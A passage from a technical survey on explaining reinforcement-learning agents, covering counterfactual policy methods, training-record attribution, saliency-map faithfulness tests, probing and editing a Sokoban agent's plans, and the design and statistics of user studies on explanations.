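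COUNTERPOL came close to its targets in all the games tested. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, it started with a policy whose average return was 235.6 and reached 245.0 for a target of 250 and 450.6 for a target of 450. The paper reports that nearer targets needed fewer updates, but there are exceptions. From a starting return of 368.2, COUNTERPOL needed about 1,340 updates to lower the return to 250 and only 108 to lower it to 50.

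The most interesting results describe how the behaviour changed. In Lunar Lander, the original policy had an average return of 50. The spacecraft started slowly, dropped quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, it descended more evenly and landed further left, and with 150 it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it went into free fall and landed outside the flags. A developer could learn from this which behaviours reduced the agent's reward. But these descriptions cover a handful of rollouts, and other policies might reach the same return in other ways.

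The braking agent shows why such a comparison may not reveal what a policy responds to. To raise its average return from −0.60 to −0.30, it has to brake for 94% of obstacles instead of 88%. Brake logits of $4.75L - 2$ and $4L + 0.75O - 2$ both achieve this. The two policies behave identically in training, so they score the same on the objective.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose replacing the return with a measure of a specific behaviour, $m(\pi)$:

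$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_\pi \big|m(\pi) - m^*\big| + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

The target $m^*$ is the desired level of the behaviour. Tailgating, for instance, could be measured as the average probability of not slowing down across a fixed set of observations in which another car is close ahead. Computing this requires only the policy's outputs for those observations, not rollouts, although the penalty still requires a set of states on which to compare the two policies. For example, they measure collision behaviour using six hand-picked observations in which the car is about to crash.

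They have not implemented the method, and they note that choosing the observations is difficult. One policy may overtake when the car in front is 20 metres away and another when it is 10 metres away, and a measure that uses only the first situation would miss the second policy's overtaking. The choice of states for the penalty also matters. For the braking agent, let $m$ be the probability of braking for an obstacle with the light off, which is 0.119, and set the target to 0.881. The policy $4O - 2$ reaches the target exactly. If the penalty uses only training states, it is zero because this policy and the original agree in all of them, so the method would count a switch from the light to the obstacle as no change.

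### Removing bad experiences from the training record

Changing an agent's training can also change its policy. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tests whether an agent's decisions depend on its bad experiences, such as collisions or leaving the road. It records every update during training, then replays the updates from the same starting point in three ways. One replay keeps every update, another skips those from bad experiences, and the third keeps those updates but removes their penalties.

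The agent drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and learned in six stages. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in the three stages where the edits made a clear difference:

| Stage | Full record | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with four turns | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the penalties did at least as much damage as removing the experiences, likely because the agent still learns from the dangerous action about its progress along the road, but not about the penalty.

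For single decisions, the researchers looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the agent's choice. They examined 47 decisions shortly before one of the edited policies failed. In 46 of them, editing a small group made the original agent choose the failing policy's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough. In one example, the agent braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight ahead. It had left the road by going straight there in training episode 435. With that experience, the agent valued braking and steering left 6.14 higher than going straight, but without it, the agent valued going straight 1.49 higher. Removing only the penalty from the experience left braking and steering left ahead by 0.48, so most of the effect came from the penalty.

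These results are unusually precise because the agent stored its action values in a table, where an update changes one entry and a replay can reproduce the original training exactly. In a deep network, each update changes weights that affect many states, and the researchers expect that only approximate versions of the method would be possible. Even for this agent, a replay does not show what would have happened in a new training run, since an agent without the bad experiences would have explored differently. The study also lacks a control that removes the same number of ordinary updates, which matters because bad experiences made up 22% of the record in the full task. Many choices in that task were close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small edits could easily reverse them.

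If the braking agent's crashes were missing from its record, every remaining return would be 0 and the agent would not learn to brake. This comparison would correctly trace its braking to the crashes. But the light was on in every crash, so we cannot tell from the record whether the agent learned to brake for the light or for the obstacle.

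## Checking an explanation against the network

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determines the network's output. A saliency map can look sensible and still be unfaithful. Researchers can test faithfulness without asking anyone whether the explanation seems convincing. They usually begin with quick tests that can expose a bad method, then move on to more laborious ones that can support a particular claim.

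### Randomizing the weights

If an explanation shows what an agent has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers. They randomized the network layer by layer, starting at the output, and made a new saliency map after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the learned weights in all the others. They compared each map with the original by rank correlation between the pixels' scores and by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

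Gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without a trained network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the network does. When the braking agent is on a clear road with the light off, both inputs are 0, so gradient times input gives 0 whatever the weights are.

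Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although a network trained this way has learned nothing general about digits.

Passing the randomization test proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise passes easily, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Failing isn't conclusive either. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, the later layers can't respond to it, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark in both cases. In their tests, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient under randomization but was better at finding the pixels that affected the output. *Revisiting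 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the test on Deep Q-Network agents for four Atari games. They compared five methods that alter the picture and record how the output changes. Two of them were Greydanus and colleagues' blur method and SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action. The others were:

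- Occlusion covers one square at a time with a single colour.
- RISE hides random parts of the picture, repeats this with many different masks, and averages the results.
- LIME divides the picture into segments, blacks out different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs.

Most of the maps depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient maps had in the tests on classifiers. But randomizing the output layer, which turns the agent's internal activity into action values, changed the blur method's maps relatively little. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them hardly helped, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to the weights. The original score counts changes in every output, so it tends to be high wherever a blur disturbs the last hidden layer, largely regardless of the output weights.

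### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

A map that depends on the weights can still be wrong about which inputs matter most. The deletion test replaces the inputs one after another, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and averages the output $f$ over all the steps:

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements and $n$ is the number of inputs. A low score is good because the output should fall quickly if the ranking is right. The insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high insertion score is good. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers instead measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the change in the output, but methods designed to produce scores that add up pass that test automatically.

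When the braking agent has an obstacle ahead and the light on, a tester can replace its inputs with 0 one at a time, in the order a map ranks them. If the map correctly ranks the light first, the probability of braking falls from 0.881 to 0.119 at the first replacement and stays there, for a score of 0.373. If it ranks the obstacle first, the probability doesn't fall until the second replacement, and the score is 0.627, which is worse. On a clear road with the light off, both inputs are already 0, so every ranking gets the same score. The tester would have to replace them with 1 to tell the rankings apart.

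Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, used deletion to score more than 15 saliency methods on a large image classifier, and the ranking changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 0.9, so $x_2$ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Gradient times input gives the first ranking, and the plain gradient gives the second.

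Insertion gave more stable rankings, but because of a flaw in the test. The test starts with a picture unlike anything the network saw in training, and 80% of the score comes from such unnatural pictures, so maps score higher if they quickly restore something recognizable. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried removed information without also making the picture unnatural.

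A high insertion score also doesn't show that the network reached its output in the usual way. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for the maps with the highest insertion scores. Their maps scored higher than every other method they tested, but looked fragmented and noisy. They then switched off enough of the internal features that had supported the original prediction to halve its probability, and repeated the test. In two standard image classifiers, the maps kept about 80% of their score. The partly restored pictures must have produced the right output mostly through other features.

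### Five methods on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues compared their five methods by insertion, because deletion is too similar to how the methods make their maps. In 1,000 states of each game, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture.

A Deep Q-Network's estimate for an action combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, which is how much better or worse that action is:

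$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

The researchers therefore scored every map twice. One score follows the advantage of the chosen action as the picture reappears. The other follows the whole action value, which they use as a measure of the state value. The table gives the average scores when black covers the hidden pixels:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME (best of three versions) | Random map |
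|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, state value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, state value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, state value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, state value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
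| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

No method scored best in every test. SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games. The paper recommends occlusion and RISE for state values, though in this table occlusion leads in only two games and LIME leads in the other two. RISE did better when random noise covered the hidden pixels instead of black, and it then had the highest state-value scores in every game except Breakout. None of the methods did well on the advantage with noise, and a random map scored higher than all of them in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

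These scores partly measure whether the method and the test hide pixels in the same way. When the researchers made occlusion maps with grey squares instead of black ones, the state-value score for Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the test that hid pixels with noise, but the scores in the test that hid them with black fell to about the level of a random map. The researchers had also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen those with good insertion scores, so the benchmark compares methods already tuned to this kind of test.

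The difference between state value and advantage is probably the most useful result. None of the SARFA maps examined highlighted the game's score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The display helps the agent predict its return but may have little effect on which action is best. A method that compares actions is therefore better suited to explaining why an agent moved left.

### Equal scores and different reasons

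Methods with nearly the same score can also give different reasons for a decision. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied six policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one customer at a time. Each customer is a node with features such as location, demand and delivery window. Afifi explained the choices with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input.

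Altering the top-ranked node changed the policy's choice in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the policy. Averaged over the policies, the three methods (gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) were within 2 percentage points of each other. But for the policies built on a standard attention network, the gradient assigned about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned over 40% to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned the largest share to the current state of the route. A dispatcher could conclude from the gradient map that the van went to a customer because of the size of the order, and from the integrated gradients map that it went because the delivery window was about to close.

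The test can't distinguish these accounts because it alters whole customers, while the accounts differ about which of the customer's features mattered. Suppose the braking agent's input has a single node, the scene ahead, which contains both the obstacle and the light. One map credits only the light and another only the obstacle, so both rank the same node first. Deleting that node sets both inputs to 0, and the probability of braking falls from 0.881 to 0.119. The maps get the same score, although only one of them is right. To find out which, a tester has to change the obstacle and the light separately.

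Some inputs tie because they matter equally. For the agent that brakes if either the light or the obstacle is present, deleting the light first gives the same curve as deleting the obstacle first, and neither input should be ranked higher.

It is also hard to tell whether a rate of about 50% is high, because Afifi reports no comparison with altering a randomly chosen customer. The control is a policy with random weights. With random weights, altering the top node changed the choice in 27% of steps for the attention network and in 12% and 14% for two networks designed for graphs. Part of the attention network's result therefore seems to come from its architecture rather than its training. Copies of the same policy trained from different random starts had the same top node only about half the time. This needn't be a fault in the explanations, since the copies may make their choices in different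 ways.

### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

A tester can also change the network's internal activity. The researchers who blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws did this by editing its weights. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used internal changes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to test whether an agent with no built-in planning plans ahead.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three layers with memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

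Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent would plan using two concepts, each defined for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's internal activity. A probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ for one square and computes a score for each of the five possible answers:

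$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

$w_k$ is a learned list of 32 weights for answer $k$. With only 160 weights in all, a probe can hardly work out a plan by itself, so accurate predictions suggest that the agent has already worked one out. Averaged over the five answers, the probes' F1 scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.87 to 0.93 for the box pushes, depending on the layer. Probes given the raw contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25, respectively. One square reveals little about the rest of the board, so these scores are easy to beat, but adding the eight neighbouring squares raised them only to 0.46 and 0.52.

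When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one example, the agent planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, it had replaced this route with a longer one. In other examples, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until the agent changed one.

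These are selected examples, but measurements support them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 ticks before it could act, the probes predicted its later behaviour better with each successive tick. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. We would expect this pattern if the agent searches back from the far end a few squares at a time.

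The agent might still form these routes without using them to choose its moves. To find out, Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into its memory by adding a probe's weights to the activity for a square:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

The researchers used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

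| Layer changed | Long path walked, probe weights | Long path walked, random weights | Box pushed the long way, probe weights | Box pushed the long way, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In every layer, adding the probe weights redirected the agent much more often than adding random weights. Results for the random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five sets, so some of them must have redirected the agent quite often. Making the added weights much larger or smaller reduced the success rate.

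The researchers could also make the agent play better, an important test because simply damaging the agent might push it onto a worse route. In 200 further corridor levels, the agent always failed unless it had waiting time. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that moved the blocking box aside, let it solve levels without waiting. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the arrow into the corridor worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than random weights.

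This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the explanation predicted specific new behaviour and the agent then produced it. But the result depends on naming the concept correctly. Suppose the braking agent has a neuron that encodes the value of the light. Because the light and the obstacle always appear together in training, a probe could read the presence of an obstacle perfectly from this neuron there. Adding the probe's "obstacle" weights to the neuron would also make the agent more likely to brake. Both results would seem to confirm that the agent detects obstacles, and only a state with just one of the two cues would show that the neuron follows the light.

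Such a coincidence is less likely in Sokoban because the levels vary so much. The routes also formed in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where the researchers had removed the agent's figure. But most of the evidence comes from a single agent in a game that suits this kind of search unusually well. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

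### Systems with known answers

All these tests are indirect, because nobody has a complete account of how a trained network works to check an explanation against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) argues that a small decision tree is a poor test of an explanation method, because anyone can read the right explanation off it, and that a deep network would be a good test if anyone knew the right explanation. Planting a known answer in the network helps to some extent. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, knew that their cheating agents used the hint pixels, but not how the rest of the network worked.

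Maier and colleagues looked for a complex system that people already understand completely, and chose the Atari 2600 console. They wrote two emulators that run the original game programs, whereas Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the games. On all 64 games they tested, both emulators matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel of every frame for a fixed series of inputs.

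Their emulators are also differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the screen back to the joystick or to a byte of the game program. This takes a trick, because a console works with bits that are either 0 or 1, and such steps have no useful gradient. For each step of this kind, the emulator computes the exact value $h$ and a smooth approximation $s$, and outputs

$$s + \text{stop}(h - s)$$

The function $\text{stop}$ makes the gradient calculation treat $h - s$ as a constant. The output therefore equals $h$, while its gradient equals the gradient of $s$.

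In Space Invaders, the console's wiring shows that the joystick moves the cannon. Yet a simple gradient from the screen to the joystick is zero everywhere, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect on the picture. The gradient is lost because the cannon's position on the screen is a whole number. With a smooth approximation of the position, the entire gradient for pushing right falls on the cannon, as it should.

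The emulator makes the game machine fully known, so it shows which byte of memory produced a pixel. It can't show which pixel made an agent move left, because the agent is a separate network with millions of unexplained weights. Maier and colleagues have not yet studied a trained agent or compared explanation methods, and their gradients come from approximations even where the picture is exact. For the braking agent, a perfect emulator of the vehicle would show that the obstacle sensor switches on the warning light, but not whether the policy responds to the sensor or the light.

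## Measuring whether people understand the agent better

People can receive a faithful explanation and still not know what the agent will do. Suppose a passenger in the braking agent's vehicle learns, correctly, that the agent relies on the warning light. If they have only seen the light come on when there is an obstacle, they may not realise that the agent will drive into one when the light fails. Most passengers would probably prefer to hear that the agent brakes because something is in the way. That explanation is false, but it correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in every training situation.

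Both explanations would get the same score in a study with questions only about familiar situations, and the false one might score higher in a satisfaction survey. *XRL-Bench* warns that relying too much on human ratings can reward persuasive explanations, because people tend to favour simple ones.

### What each measure can show

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, and not only what they think of it. The common measures answer different questions:

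| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | People can anticipate single decisions | Common sense may be enough, and some explanations give the answer away |
| Predicting success | People know when to rely on the agent | If the agent nearly always succeeds, so does the guess that it will |
| Choosing the better agent | People can rank agents | They may not know why one is better |
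| Spotting a fault | People can find a particular defect | The test covers only faults that the researchers knew about |
| Rating satisfaction or trust | People like the explanation and may use it | They may have misunderstood the agent |

Predictions of an agent's next action are easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one correctly is little evidence that a person understands its plan. Gyevnar and Towers therefore also suggest asking people to identify the agent's goal, or the change to a scene that would alter its action. They would keep the ratings too, to detect gaps between confidence and performance. These gaps matter because someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

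### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four parts of the map at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice. One group saw only the choice, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing how much of each type of reward was expected, and a fourth saw the choice with both the maps and the bars. Because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations.

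At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic concepts worth 25% each, with small adjustments for extra insights and mistakes.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

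The combination clearly did best, but the last two rows each include the people who saw both explanations, so they don't show how well either explanation works alone. The researchers also assigned explanations to whole laboratory sessions, but their tests treat every participant as independent. If people in the same session resembled each other, the true p-values are higher.

Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Some of them may have been repeating the tutorial, which introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. All eight people who noticed that the agent was too cautious about hitting its own side had also seen the bars, and they are less likely to have been repeating the tutorial. The saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people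 who noticed this had seen the maps.

The predictions were less encouraging. No group predicted better as the session went on, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. At three more, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Having both explanations also slowed people down by more than the two separate delays combined. That group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

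### Which moments to show

A saliency map explains one moment, so someone has to choose which one. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested how much that choice matters. They recruited 133 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. About half saw randomly chosen moments. The others saw important moments picked by a version of *HIGHLIGHTS*, based on large gaps between the values of the best and second-best actions. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, made with relevance propagation and overlaid on the game in green.

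Participants first selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They then chose the better agent in each of three pairs.

| Videos shown | Object score, all three agents | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction with first task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
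| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Showing people important moments instead of random ones raised the object score significantly, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also helped people choose the better agent, though this effect was significant only without maps. People who saw random moments without maps did little better than chance at choosing the better agent.

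The saliency maps produced no significant improvement. The results came close to significance when people shown random moments chose between agents (p = 0.062) and when people shown important moments described the strategies in their own words (p = 0.088). But among people shown random moments, the object score was half as high with the maps as without them. The paper reports p = 0.965 for this comparison, apparently from a one-sided test for improvement. A test for harm would have given about 0.035, so the maps may have made people's answers worse.

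Huber and colleagues had checked that their maps depended on the network's learned weights, but the maps hardly changed with the action they were supposed to explain. That makes them a poor guide to why the agent chose one action over another. In pilot tests, some people also thought an agent was good if its map was spread over many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Fewer than a third of participants' reasons for their answers mentioned the green areas.

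The object scores are also uncertain, because nobody knew exactly what the agents relied on. The researchers based the correct answers largely on what they knew of each agent's training, but an agent rewarded for eating power pills does not necessarily rely on them as a person would. A follow-up study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward bars.

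### Confidence without accuracy

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured both opinions and performance. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind by choosing the agent's goal from this list.

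| Explanation | Goal identified | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the video and the sentence almost equally, although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. With the saliency map, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With the sentence, only 21% of the very confident answers were right.

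SARFA's result is striking because its maps had helped chess players solve more puzzles, although the two tasks are very different. A map of important pieces can help a chess player find a good move, but highlighting a ghost in Pac-Man doesn't show whether the agent has learned to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it.

The forecast's score comes mostly from one goal, losing a life. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus sign. They got it right 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The video did well on more than one goal, but it also showed people much more of the agent's behaviour. Comparing it with an ordinary clip of the same length would show whether choosing a similar situation helped.

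### Common faults in these studies

*CausalXRL* (2026) tested cause-and-effect diagrams on eight experienced strategy game players. All eight predicted correctly with the diagrams and four did without them, so four people did better with the diagrams and nobody did worse. If the diagrams made no difference, a split that one-sided would still occur one time in eight. The paper describes the study as too small for statistical comparisons and presents the result as suggestive.

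Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked which action the tree would choose. The inputs had names such as "Feature 12", so people could answer correctly by following the branches, without knowing what the features meant in the game. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a better test. It explained why a group of agents had failed at a task on one map, then asked people to predict what would happen on another. The researchers also varied the order of the methods and included attention checks. Participants predicted better with these explanations than with an older kind, but there was no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either kind helped.

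Crowd workers new to the subject are easy to recruit, but they may skip or misunderstand the material. Huber and colleagues excluded five people from one task and eleven from the other for not watching the videos properly. Towers and colleagues had no attention checks after the introduction, and several participants said they were confused. Even in a careful study, results from beginners may not apply well to engineers. In Huber and colleagues' study, people with AI training seemed to benefit more from saliency maps, but each group had only four or five of them.

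Random guessing is the wrong baseline because people favor some answers over others. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants who saw only a sentence about the agent's next action chose "survive" 36% of the time. They were right for 46.5% of the agents that were trying to survive. That is 21.5 percentage points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but only 10.5 points above 36%. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, which would measure such preferences directly.

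If an agent always makes the obvious move, people can predict it without the explanation by asking what they would do themselves. Agents with odd goals or planted faults, such as the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, make a harder test. A gridworld may also be so small that people can work out the answer without the explanation.

Frost and colleagues' participants often assumed that an agent that succeeded in one room would succeed everywhere. Atrey and colleagues warn that researchers' own expectations also strongly influence what they see in a saliency map. Studies should therefore include agents that succeed in some places and fail in others, and researchers should decide on the correct answers in advance.

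### Choosing a mask for its effect on the viewer

One response to these misreadings is to predict them. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, proposed choosing the saliency mask that makes an observer most likely to infer the right policy. They assume that the observer has a list of possible policies and reasons about them in the same way as the agent's own model. After seeing state $s$ with mask $m$, the observer gives policy $\pi$ a probability of

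$$P(\pi \mid s,m) \propto \exp\Big\{-D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_m)\big)\Big\}$$

where $s_m$ is the masked state. If the mask keeps the highlighted part and hides the rest, a policy seems likely when the highlighted part alone would make it act much as it does on the full picture. The method then picks the mask that gives the agent's real policy the highest probability.

This works well for the braking agent. Suppose there is an obstacle, the light is on, and the observer thinks the agent responds either to the light ($4L-2$) or to the obstacle ($4O-2$). Hidden inputs count as 0. Highlighting the light gives the correct policy a probability of 0.82, and highlighting the obstacle gives it 0.18, so the method highlights the light.

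Now suppose the agent responds equally to both ($2O+2L-2$), and the observer's only other candidate is the policy that responds to the light:

| Highlighted | Probability given to the correct policy |
|---|---|
| Light | 0.42 |
| Obstacle | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.50 |

The method highlights only the obstacle, although the light matters just as much to this agent. Showing the light would make the observer think of the other policy. A real passenger who didn't know about the two candidate policies would probably conclude that the agent responds only to the obstacle.

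Persiani and Hellström's own example has the same feature. Their agent earns reward for walking on red cells, and its masks highlight red cells and obstacles. The masks leave out other colours because those would suggest other policies, so a colour's absence doesn't show that the agent ignores it. The paper includes only a few example pictures and reports no test of the masks on people. A test in which people only named the agent's goal would favour masks with this kind of omission. People would also need to predict what the agent does when someone changes the parts that the mask left out.

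### How many people a study needs

Suppose people watch an agent and choose which of three videos shows what it will do next. Guessing gives $p_0 = 1/3$, and the researchers want to detect a true success rate of $p_1 = 1/2$. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, using a two-sided test, and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.842. If each person answers one question, the number of people needed is approximately

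$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.924 + 0.421}{0.167}\right)^2 \approx 65.1$$

which rounds up to 66. An exact test needs about 70, because the number of correct answers can only be a whole number.

This would show that people do better than guessing, but not that the explanation is the reason. To test whether the explanation helps, the study needs a second group that sees no explanation. If that group only guesses, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives 137 people per group, or 274 in total.

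Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who understands the agent will tend to answer many of the questions correctly. With $m$ questions per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between one person's answers, the total number of answers needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs $137 \times 2.8 / 10$, or 39 people. The questions should also cover different situations, because Anderson and colleagues' results differed a lot from one decision to the next.

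The number of people needed depends heavily on how well people do without explanations. If the group with no explanation gets 40% right instead of 33%, detecting a rise to 50% takes 388 people per group with one question each, or 109 with ten. A small pilot without explanations is worth running before deciding how many people to recruit.
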